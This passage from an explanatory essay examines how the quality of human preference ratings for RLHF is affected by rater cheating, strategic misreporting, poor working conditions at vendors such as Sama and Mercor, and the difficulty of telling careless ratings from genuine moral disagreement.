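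Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a simpler alternative to peer prediction. A trusted evaluator checks a random sample of the work, and workers receive full pay for the rest. This gives them a stronger incentive to be honest than many peer-prediction schemes do. A teaching assistant can be the evaluator when students grade each other's work, but on a contested ethical question the evaluator's judgment would be just another opinion.

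### Raters who copy a chatbot

Raters who want to save effort can ask a chatbot instead of answering at random. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers used a language model for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk. Choosing between two answers takes less work than writing a summary, so raters may be less tempted to use a chatbot, but chatbots have become much better since then.

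Raters who copy a chatbot's answers do more harm than raters who answer at random, because copying pushes ratings in one direction. If the chatbot usually recommends staying with one's parents, every rater who copies it adds a rating in favour of staying, and the new model learns the chatbot's values. Copiers will often pass the usual quality checks, because a chatbot tends to repeat its answers and get obvious gold questions right, and raters who use the same chatbot agree with each other.

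*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to deal with raters who copy a chatbot's answers. The company first gets a chatbot's answers to the same questions. Raters gain points for agreeing with another rater on one question. They lose points if their answer to that question matches the other rater's answer to a different question on which the chatbot gave the same response. For someone who only copies the chatbot, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. Careful raters can still score well because they notice things the chatbot missed.

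In tests on two datasets of subjective judgements with simulated cheats, this method was the most reliable for groups of raters that mixed different kinds of cheating. It detects people who copy or guess on some questions, but may miss those who form a view and then blend it with the chatbot's. It also gives no credit to an honest rater who happens to agree with the chatbot every time.

### Raters who exaggerate to get their way

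Some careful raters may misreport their views because they care about the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that in a standard model of RLHF with pooled ratings, a rater can always gain by exaggerating. For example, a rater who slightly prefers cautious advice, and would honestly choose it in 70% of close cases, can exaggerate by choosing it every time.

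Raters can also gain by lying about how they rank the answers they like less. When every pair gets the same number of ratings, a reward model ranks answers by their total number of wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters who understand this have a reason to misreport. In the earlier example of nine volunteers, "go" and "stay" would tie with ten wins each, and "wait" would have seven. A volunteer who honestly ranks them "go", "stay", "wait" can break the tie by claiming to prefer "wait" to "stay". That takes a win from "stay", so "go" comes first.

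*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that even one strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. However, one person usually has little influence in a pool of thousands, and such proofs show what raters could gain by answering strategically, not that they do so.

Preventing this completely can greatly reduce the average benefit. The same researchers prove that a method that makes honesty the best policy for each of k raters may achieve only 1/k of the possible average benefit in the worst case, which is 2.5% with 40 raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

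Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, avoid the problem by giving more weight to raters who have been accurate in the past. They prove that raters then do best by being honest. But the method requires the company to learn the right answer eventually, as a navigation app does when road sensors show whether there was a traffic jam. There is no such check for an ethical question like whether the user should have taken the job.

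Kleine Buening and colleagues' own remedy estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median instead of the average, so it doesn't need a right answer to check ratings against. If five raters' scores for an answer are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, both the average and the median are 1. If the last rater claims 30, the average jumps to 6.4, but the median stays at 1. Under some further assumptions, raters then have little to gain by lying, and the gain shrinks as they rate more pairs. Many datasets don't have enough ratings from each person to estimate their preferences this way.

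Like majority vote, the median ignores how strongly an outvoted minority objects. The scores alone can't show whether strong objectors are exaggerating, so a company that wants to take serious harm into account has to ask them why they object.

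## What do poor working conditions do to the data?

Bonuses and quality checks have limited effect if raters don't have time to read the answers or don't feel safe saying what they think. Journalists, unions and researchers have documented low pay, tight deadlines, distressing material and sudden dismissals among the people who label data and rate answers for AI companies. The evidence that these conditions harm workers is much stronger than the evidence about how they change what a model learns.

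### Kenyan workers and ChatGPT's safety filter

In late 2021, OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people in Kenya did the work. Their labels trained a detector that OpenAI built into ChatGPT and also used to remove toxic text from training data. The workers were making moral judgements for a vendor under a quota, although this wasn't RLHF because they weren't comparing answers.

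*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers. Sama disputed several of the findings.

| Condition | Perrigo's findings | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; some workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

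OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

The dispute over quotas matters for the data. At 250 passages a shift, a worker has about two minutes for each, compared with almost eight at 70. Some passages were well over 1,000 words, which would take a typical adult more than four minutes to read. If the workers' figure is right, they can't have read many long passages in full.

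One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label a story as sexual violence when a character's consent was ambiguous. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply. If the researchers never replied, she had to use her own moral judgment to answer a question about OpenAI's policy.

All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading a graphic passage. Sama stopped the work in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. Most of the team moved to projects without the $70 monthly bonus for explicit content, and others lost their jobs. Perrigo documented the conditions but didn't test whether the labels were accurate.

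Some of the workers later organised. TIME reported that Richard Mathenge, who had worked on the OpenAI project, was one of 150 African AI workers who voted to form a union in May 2023.

### Conditions for American raters in 2025 and 2026

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found many of the same problems in the United States. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited participants through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be overrepresented.

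The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median paid week was 29 hours. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% earned anything for time without tasks. Someone who worked the median week at the median wage and waited another eight hours unpaid would average less than $12 an hour. More than half received no pay for the tests that qualified them for jobs. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents, usually without pay.

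Specialists earn more but can lose their work just as suddenly. In *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, Vermes describes a woman with an Ivy League doctorate who was living on food stamps when she applied to Mercor. She took a role she remembered as "philosophy intelligence analyst", at $55 an hour, and the contract ended about two weeks later. Mercor also cancelled thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates, according to Wilkins.

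Many raters can't discuss these problems openly because their contracts include confidentiality clauses. Most of the workers in 凤凰网's feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

Some workers have sued over being hired as independent contractors, who in the United States don't have employees' rights to a minimum wage and overtime pay. By April 2026, Mercor had faced three class actions in seven months over its use of contractors, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Morse (2026), in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, reports a similar claim on behalf of thousands of college students and others, alleging that the company controlled their assignments, pay and methods.

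A data breach at Mercor led to at least seven more suits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews and screenshots of contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

### Deadlines

A time limit can turn an hourly wage into a fixed payment per task. Vendors often estimate how long each task should take, and a rater at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that anyone who takes longer isn't paid for the extra minutes. At $14 an hour, a five-minute task pays $1.17, so a rater who spends ten minutes on it earns $7 an hour. More than half of the workers given such estimates said the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

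Specialists also work under time limits. A communications expert told bianet that a client had drastically cut the time for each task and withheld pay when a task ran over. The client also tripled the number of people on the project, so workers had to compete for tasks.

A typical adult would need about five minutes to read two 600-word answers to the job-abroad question. A rater with a five-minute limit would have to skim them or judge them by their opening lines. The rater might therefore favour answers that give a verdict at once over answers that work through what each choice would mean for the parents.

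In Mao and colleagues' experiment, workers paid per graph found fewer dips in stars' brightness than those paid per minute. This shows that haste can reduce accuracy, but not how it affects ethical ratings.

Deadlines may also affect which questions get ratings. More than 60% of the union's respondents said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time, and a third did so frequently every week. If raters skip the long, difficult dilemmas, the dataset will contain fewer of them, or only raters willing to rush will rate them.

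### Fatigue

Raters who don't know when the next project will arrive have reason to keep working when tired. After losing her first project, Katya, the Mercor contractor in 凤凰网's feature, accepted another on a Sunday evening. The introductory meeting began 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. The blog post *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (Almost Social, 2026) quotes a scene in which raters ask whether a batch of tasks will leave them time to sleep and, when nobody replies, trade tips on staying awake.

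These anecdotes show that some raters are tired, but they don't show whether tiredness makes their ratings worse. A vendor could test this by having raters judge the same few pairs of answers near the start of one shift and near the end of a later one. As with other carelessness, a shared habit, such as choosing the shorter answer, would damage the data more than random errors would.

Late, unpredictable work may also change who does the rating. People looking after a parent or a small child are less likely to be free at 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening, but they would know more than most about what the job-abroad question involves.

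### Does high pay make people rush?

For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers about their pay and treatment. They received 207 responses and discarded 59 as spam or incomplete. The lowest pay respondents would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. The researchers concluded that pay around the minimum wage is reasonable, and that much lower or much higher pay seems to reduce quality.

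There is little evidence that high pay reduces quality. It rests largely on one worker's survey comment that very high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. In the same survey, 49% of respondents said higher pay would make them try harder, and 73% said bonuses would. The experiments on proofreading and on Drafty didn't find that higher pay harmed quality.

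The worker's explanation also suggests that the problem is competition for tasks. On Mechanical Turk, people can usually keep taking tasks until none are left, so the fastest workers earn the most from a well-paid batch. A developer can avoid this by reserving a fixed number of tasks for each rater. The developer then has no reason to keep pay low.

### Fear of rejection

When a client on Mechanical Turk rejects a worker's task, the worker loses the payment and may lose access to future jobs. Huang and colleagues accepted only people whose clients had approved at least 97% of their tasks, and they note that many clients require a higher rate. Respondents complained that clients often reject work without giving a reason.

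This fear can make people more careful, as it seems to have done in Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment. It may also lead raters to guess what the client wants on ethical questions, though this is an inference rather than a measured effect.

Fear can also make workers misreport who they are. About 80% of Huang's respondents said they would answer a question untruthfully if they felt it violated their privacy. 52% said they would do so when asked about their age, and 41% when asked about their gender. These answers don't measure how often people lie, but even moderate misreporting would distort comparisons between groups. If 20% of the men and 20% of the women in an evenly split pool reported the wrong gender, the measured difference between men's and women's ratings would shrink to 60% of its true size.

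### Unclear instructions and nobody to ask

Of the workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, 86% said the standards they had to meet were somewhat or very unclear. One former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said the projects were subjective but the company liked to treat them as objective. A reviewer who was not a business expert marked down this worker's work. Managers often advised workers to raise their average score by completing more tasks instead of appealing.

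There is measured evidence that clarifying unclear instructions changes the ratings. OpenAI's researchers agreed far more often on summaries they had discussed, and a written definition narrowed regional differences in Davani and colleagues' study. But greater agreement isn't an improvement if the developer wants to know what different people think.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Of Huang's respondents, 69% said it would help to know the purpose of a confusing question. Katya had to judge whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate, which is hard without knowing whether the chatbot is for schoolchildren or accountants.

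Companies can also instruct raters to judge answers they only partly understand. Google used to encourage raters to pass on answers that required expertise they lacked. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the company began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical knowledge could then judge the answers about antidepressants on warmth alone.

### Does distress change what raters prefer?

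Even raters who never label abuse for a safety filter may read conversations about suicide or violence. In the union's survey, 62% of workers said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1% had a limit on how long they worked with sensitive material.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that this strain could alter a model's values. They use "rater state" to mean a rater's mood, attention and self-control at the time of rating. They predict that raters under sustained strain will prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally, and that delay any suggestion of practical help.

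Suppose raters would normally be split evenly between an answer that only comforts a grieving user and one that also suggests a support group. If a fraction f of the ratings come from strained raters, who choose the comforting answer more often by δ, the pooled probability becomes:

0.5 + f × δ

In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, which raises the pooled probability from 0.50 to 0.53 and the score gap from 0 to 0.12. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, as in earlier examples, the last training step multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3. A model that initially gave both answers equally often would then give the comforting one 77% of the time.

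If poor working conditions pushed most raters' judgments in the same direction, collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the bias. Testing the reward model on other ratings from the same people wouldn't reveal it either, because those ratings would share it.

Raters who share working conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If raters work in groups of n and their ratings within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

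The numbers in these examples are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. They did not measure how many raters are under strain, how far strain shifts their preferences or how strongly their ratings are correlated. They also point out that most public evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from rating answers. The direction of the effect is uncertain too, since a rater who reads about violence all week might become numb and find comforting answers too sentimental.

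A model that comforts people too readily wouldn't prove the hypothesis either. Chi and colleagues' study suggests that untrained raters can reward excessive validation because they don't notice it, even when they aren't unusually distressed.

A company could test this hypothesis with records it may already have of what each person rated, when, and how much disturbing material they had seen beforehand. The hypothesis gains support if raters choose comforting answers more often as their exposure grows, even on similar prompts, and loses support if their choices stay stable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose measuring the style of publicly available models, but that can't show whether raters' distress caused the style.

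### High turnover

Respondents to the union's survey had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and projects can last only days. Lambert observes that buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, which suggests that vendors need time to get ratings right. But this is an expectation based on experience, and it doesn't show how much of any improvement comes from raters learning and how much from better instructions.

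Turnover can also change a model's values if raters from some groups are more likely to leave than others. Suppose half of the group A raters leave the pool in which 70% of raters come from group A, which favours taking the job abroad, and 30% from group B. If the vendor replaces them with people from B, A's share falls to 35%. The pooled probability of choosing the job drops from 0.69 to 0.45, and the model learns to recommend staying. If people leave at random and the vendor replaces them with similar people, the balance stays the same. A developer can check whether the balance has shifted by comparing the raters in early and late batches.

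### Using a chatbot to do the rating

A rater with too little time can ask a chatbot which answer is better. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, but the article gives no number. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated how often people used AI for a summarising task, but their estimate doesn't show how often people use it to compare answers, or whether shorter deadlines make this more common.

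Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to catch copying. The software may reduce copying, but it can also make raters feel watched, and Huang's survey suggests that people who worry about their privacy are less honest about themselves. Giving raters enough time to read both answers would remove one reason to cheat.

### Harm to workers is a separate question

Even if every label the Sama workers produced was correct, it would still be unacceptable to have them read descriptions of child abuse without adequate support. An employer has a duty to protect its workers whether or not their distress affects the model.

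The argument that poor working conditions harm the data may persuade a company that treats labour as just another cost, but it is a weak basis for workers' rights. If a vendor found that exhausted raters were as accurate as rested ones, the argument would give it no reason to let anyone rest. If the problem were carelessness, closer surveillance might fix the data at a lower cost than better conditions would. A company could also replace the raters with an AI model.

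Raters can reasonably accept this work and still be entitled to safer terms, especially when better terms would cost the client little. Some people would object that raters choose the work and that many prefer it to the alternatives. About 70% of Huang's respondents said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they would elsewhere. When Sama told its staff it was ending the OpenAI work for their protection, one worker recalled replying that "it was a way to provide for our families". This is a strong objection to simply closing such projects, because the workers would lose income, but it doesn't justify the conditions.

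### What could improve conditions?

**Living wages.** At $12.50 an hour, the Sama contracts would have paid for 16,000 hours of work. An extra $2 an hour would have at least doubled most workers' take-home pay and added about $32,000 to the contracts before tax. The evidence that higher pay improves ratings is mixed, but a living wage would let more people afford to take part. It should cover training, qualification tests and time spent waiting. Deadlines have to change too, because a vendor that pays for only five minutes of a ten-minute task halves the worker's real hourly rate.

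**Rest and limits on exposure.** One worker in the union's report suggested that nobody should work with sensitive material for more than six months to a year, and that employers should then offer other work at the same pay. Equal pay is essential because if people lose a bonus when they stop reading disturbing text, as Sama's workers did, those who need the money most will try to continue. Specific warnings also help people decide what to read. Nearly a third of Huang's respondents wanted warnings that named the type of content, such as homophobia, instead of a general notice about offensive material.

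All four of Perrigo's interviewees said pressure to be productive made counselling sessions rare. Counselling therefore has to take place during paid hours, with no effect on a worker's targets. Workers also need to trust that their employer won't learn what they said. Counselling may help people cope, but it doesn't remove the cause of their distress.

A vendor that rejects a rating or suspends a rater should give a reason and let the rater appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. One former Outlier worker was suspended for three months, apparently by an automated system, until a manager intervened. Appeals about ethical questions also give the developer information it would otherwise lose. If ten raters make the same objection to a guideline, the guideline may be at fault.

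CrowdWorkSheets, which Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a framework for documenting how dataset creators chose and paid annotators, among other things. For ethical ratings, a developer could add the time allowed per item, the share of work it rejected, how many raters left and how much harmful material they saw. It could publish these figures for the whole pool without exposing anyone's identity. Documentation doesn't improve conditions by itself, but outsiders could use it to compare vendors and check whether bad conditions coincide with unusual ratings.

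Raters could contribute to these records. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) points out that they are well placed to notice when a dataset leaves out certain groups, but that dataset creators have rarely asked them. Raters would need an exemption from their confidentiality agreements to report such problems publicly.

Voluntary commitments may not be enough. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute assessed 15 platforms, including Mechanical Turk and Scale AI, and found that all fell far short of basic standards of fair work, according to TIME. A large developer can require better conditions in its contracts and pay for independent inspections, so that a vendor can't win the work by cutting wages or shortening deadlines.

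Developers could also measure how these changes affect the data. Deliberately distressing raters would be wrong, but a company that can't introduce breaks or counselling everywhere at once could choose at random which teams get them first. To test deadlines, a developer could give 200 people the same 50 pairs of answers and the same hourly pay, with a five-minute limit on each pair for half of them and no limit for the rest. Even if every pair took ten minutes, paying the raters $15 an hour would cost $25,000, a twentieth of what Lambert calls a small data contract.

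## How can careless ratings be told apart from real moral disagreement?

A vote for staying with one's parents looks the same in the data whether the rater believed in it or clicked at random. If the developer discards such votes as errors, it also discards a sincere moral view, but keeping them means training the model partly on random clicks.

In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that developers should separate careless ratings from real disagreement before deciding how to combine ratings. Researchers disagree about whether to average out raters' differences or preserve them, but both sides usually assume that every rating expresses a preference.

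### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Survey results can change dramatically when people are allowed to say they don't know, but rating tasks often force a choice.

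The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no ready-made preference and build one from whatever the question brings to mind. In experiments he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Raters could likewise choose one AI answer over another but give the rejected answer a higher score when asked to score each one.

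Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response, with examples from PRISM. Participants in PRISM chatted with language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100 on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

| Kind of response | What the chatbot did | One person's scores | Suggested treatment |
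|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion (non-attitude) | Answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Opinion built on the spot (constructed preference) | Stayed neutral on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Artefact of the question or task | Repeated the user's words and added nothing | 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
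| Genuine preference | Agreed that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve disagreement |

A rater could find the reply about Kanye West balanced one moment and evasive the next. The rater who gave a score of 47 to a reply that only repeated the question probably hadn't read it. The last example is a genuine but unsettled preference, because the researchers looked only at people whose scores had changed.

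Researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as genuine. This is weak evidence about ethics, because only four of the 44 cases involved moral or political values, and none of those four was classified as a non-attitude. The researchers also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly care about the content, so greetings were always likely to be classified as non-attitudes.

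PRISM's design may explain some of the changes. Participants saw up to four answers at once, so they might have rated the same plain greeting lower beside a warmer one than beside a worse one. Later in a conversation, they rated two answers from the same model, which could be identical. They might have given identical answers different scores because the task seemed to require a winner.

### When different wording changes the score

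In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harm of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody saw a prompt twice, so to check each rater's consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of prompts with similar meanings. They found seven and judged three equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's scores for two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

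One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to increase the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The researchers treat this as an opinion based on surface wording. But a rater who knows nothing about reactors might not realise that the requests are equally dangerous. Also, a single researcher decided which pairs of requests were equivalent.

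The paper's overall count of inconsistencies is less reliable. It counts 240 of 673 pairs of scores (36%) as inconsistent because the two scores were at least 15 points apart. But by the definitions in its appendix, about 106 of those pairs came from raters who had correctly given the worse of two different prompts a higher score.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points. They didn't measure inconsistency by repeating questions. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme:

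inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores for the theme varied as much as their scores for unrelated prompts. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13.19 points lower on average.

This shared bias matters more than random error would, because it doesn't cancel out as the developer collects more ratings. Suppose consistent raters give a prompt an average harm rating of 55 and inconsistent raters give it 42. In an evenly mixed pool, the average approaches 48.5 as more people take part. A developer with a cutoff of 50 would then classify the prompt as safe, even though the consistent raters' average would make it harmful.

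Filtering has a smaller effect than the headline figures suggest. The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five raters, using only the more consistent half changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together. The researchers didn't report how many labels would change after removing a random half, which matters because Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts.

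Careful raters can also look inconsistent on this measure. Suppose a theme contains five prompts about preventing self-harm and five asking how to do it. One rater gives all ten a score of 90. Another gives the prevention prompts 10 and the others 90, so their scores have a variance of 1,600. If random sets of either rater's scores have an average variance of 900, the first rater's ratio is 0 and the second's is 1.8. The second rater read the prompts more carefully but looks less consistent and more lenient. Some of the 13-point gap could therefore come from people who distinguish between prompts.

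### Asking again, in other words and in another order

Repeating questions is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. A developer can also reword a question without changing its meaning. For example, "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a requirement. Swapping the order of two answers identifies raters who settle for the first acceptable one.

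The researchers treat changes on repeated items as signs of non-attitudes, changes after rewording as signs of constructed preferences, and changes after reordering as signs of low effort. These signs are not conclusive, because a thoughtful person can also change their mind. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers prompted some raters to draw on their lived experience. Those raters gave 30 items an average harm score of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 from other raters. The prompting may have helped them notice harms, or they may have inferred from it what the researchers hoped to find.

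*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing how much raters agree with one another to how much each rater agrees with their own earlier answers.

| | Raters agree with one another | Raters disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters repeat their own answers** | Straightforward item | Different points of view |
| **Raters change their own answers** | Shared errors or changing values | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work |

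The study tested this with 16 people, who labelled the same texts twice, two weeks apart, for qualities such as offensiveness. They changed about a quarter of their answers. Two experts then judged which items were subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts often disagreed with each other, and their judgements didn't match the pattern in the table. The test was small and used items that had already divided raters.

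The bottom right cell is the hardest to interpret, because it combines hard questions with careless work. A rater who is torn over the job-abroad question and would choose "go" 60% of the time gives the same answer twice 52% of the time, while a rater who clicks at random does so 50% of the time. Those rates are too close to tell the two raters apart with any practical number of repeats of such questions. But the torn rater should still be consistent on easy questions, so a developer should repeat both easy and hard questions and check which answers change.

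Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over up to two weeks. The 404 people in the analysis had all passed attention checks, yet they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They changed their answers more often when they found a choice difficult, and somewhat more often when they took longer over it, which is the opposite of what we would expect from careless answering.

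Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired or have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell which from people's choices alone and also need their reasons.

### Consistent raters who mean different things

Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Each rater can score an answer the same way every time, however the prompt is worded or the answers are ordered. They will look as if they have different values, although they might agree if they were answering the same question. Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group, and testing raters' consistency cannot establish that.

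Raters from different groups may disagree because they understand a word such as "helpful" differently. To check for this, researchers can test for differential item functioning by matching raters from two groups on their overall scores and looking for items on which the groups still differ. If both groups find equally many answers helpful, but one consistently prefers comforting answers and the other practical ones, they may understand "helpful" differently. Factor analysis can show whether ratings of different items correlate in the same way in both groups.

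*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) compared hate-speech ratings from people aged 18 to 33 with older people's ratings. The ratings failed the strictest test of invariance because unexplained variation differed between the groups. They passed the weaker tests that researchers normally require before comparing averages, so the failure doesn't show that younger and older people understood hate speech differently.

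Statistics can show where groups of raters differ without showing why. Chinese raters might score the question about giving a clock as more harmful than equally strict American raters do because they know about the taboo, not because they understand "harmful" differently. A developer therefore has to interview some raters about what they took the word to mean. The developer can also replace "helpful" with separate questions about accuracy, comfort and practical use.

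### Who would a consistency filter remove?

A filter for careless raters can also remove careful ones who are torn between two answers. Liu and colleagues' bonus test requires raters to make the same choice on at least 19 of 20 repeated pairs, so careful raters pass reliably only if they almost always repeat their choices. If they repeat only 90% of their choices on hard moral questions, just 39% of them pass.

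Losing these raters makes public opinion look more decided than it is. Suppose 40% of a pool firmly prefer taking the job, 20% prefer staying just as firmly, and 40% are torn and choose each answer half the time. The pooled probability of choosing the job is 0.60. Without the torn raters, it rises to 0.67, and the score gap rises from 0.41 to 0.69. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of recommending the job by about 1,000 instead of 58.

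People who work in a second language may not know a word in one version of a prompt, so a rewording test could wrongly suggest that they lack convictions. Knowledge of a minority culture can also look like inconsistency. A Chinese rater who scores nine questions about presents as harmless and one about a clock as harmful has more varied scores than someone who has never heard of the taboo against giving clocks. A filter based on variation within a theme would be more likely to remove the Chinese rater.

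Some evidence suggests that filtering does not exclude particular groups. Among 97 PluriHarms raters, race, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent raters were. But the prompts were all in English and the raters all lived in the United States, so the result can't be extended to an international pool. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

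It would be safer for the developer to exclude raters only if they repeatedly change their answers to easy questions. On hard questions, the developer could offer an "unsure" option and keep changed answers as evidence that the rater was undecided.

### Should developers screen for reasoning ability?

In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) propose testing raters' reasoning before hiring them and giving more weight to reliable ones. They gave ten people a 20-question reasoning test, then asked them to judge whether GPT-4 had answered other reasoning questions correctly. When they judged the same answers again, people with high test scores repeated 92% of their judgements and those with low scores 45%. High scorers differed from an expert's answer key 8% of the time, compared with 34% for low scorers.

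The study had only ten participants, so one or two unusual people could account for much of the gap. The test and the task also used similar questions, so the experiment mainly shows that people who are good at reasoning puzzles are good at marking them. The puzzles had right answers, and nobody in the study judged an ethical question on which reasonable people disagree.

The main objection to screening raters with reasoning tests is that it would select for education, since people with more schooling tend to do better on such tests. The experiment can't show the size of this effect because every participant had a degree. Weighting could have a similar effect without excluding anyone. Suppose a pool is split evenly between groups A and B from the earlier example, and the developer weights A's ratings by 0.92 and B's by 0.45. The pooled probability of choosing the job rises from 0.55 to 0.67,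 even though no rater's view of what children owe their parents has changed.

Education may also affect harm ratings directly. Li and colleagues found that more educated raters tended to give lower harm scores, although together all the personal traits they measured explained only about 2% of the variation. Screening for education could therefore make harm labels slightly more lenient, while Ghafouri and colleagues' consistency filter would make them stricter, and a developer could describe either as quality control.

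Testing raters' reasoning makes more sense when the job requires reasoning, such as spotting the bad argument in an answer about benefit fraud. A good score is no reason to give more weight to a rater's view of loyalty to a friend.

### What a dataset has to record

To distinguish carelessness from disagreement, a developer needs a dataset that keeps every individual rating, including outliers, with an anonymous rater ID. Majority labels aren't enough. The other records needed depend on the explanation the developer wants to test.

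| Possible explanation | Pattern to look for | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Changed answers even on easy items | Repeated easy and hard items, with times |
| Being torn | Changed or "unsure" answers mainly on hard items | The same, plus an "unsure" option |
| Sensitivity to presentation | Changes after rewording or reordering | Exact wording, order and other answers on screen |
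| Different understanding of a word | Stable answers, but different explanations of the word | Several items per idea, raters' backgrounds and reasons |
| Moral disagreement | Stable, opposing answers from people who understand the question alike | All of the above |

Few datasets include even repeated items, the most basic check. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often raters agreed with themselves. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each adds only $250 to a $5,000 project. Rewording items takes skilled writing, and their full programme of retests, comparisons between groups and interviews raises a project's cost by at least half. A developer could reserve that programme for a sample of the ethical questions that most divide its raters.

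## Can public panels or AI judges replace hired raters?

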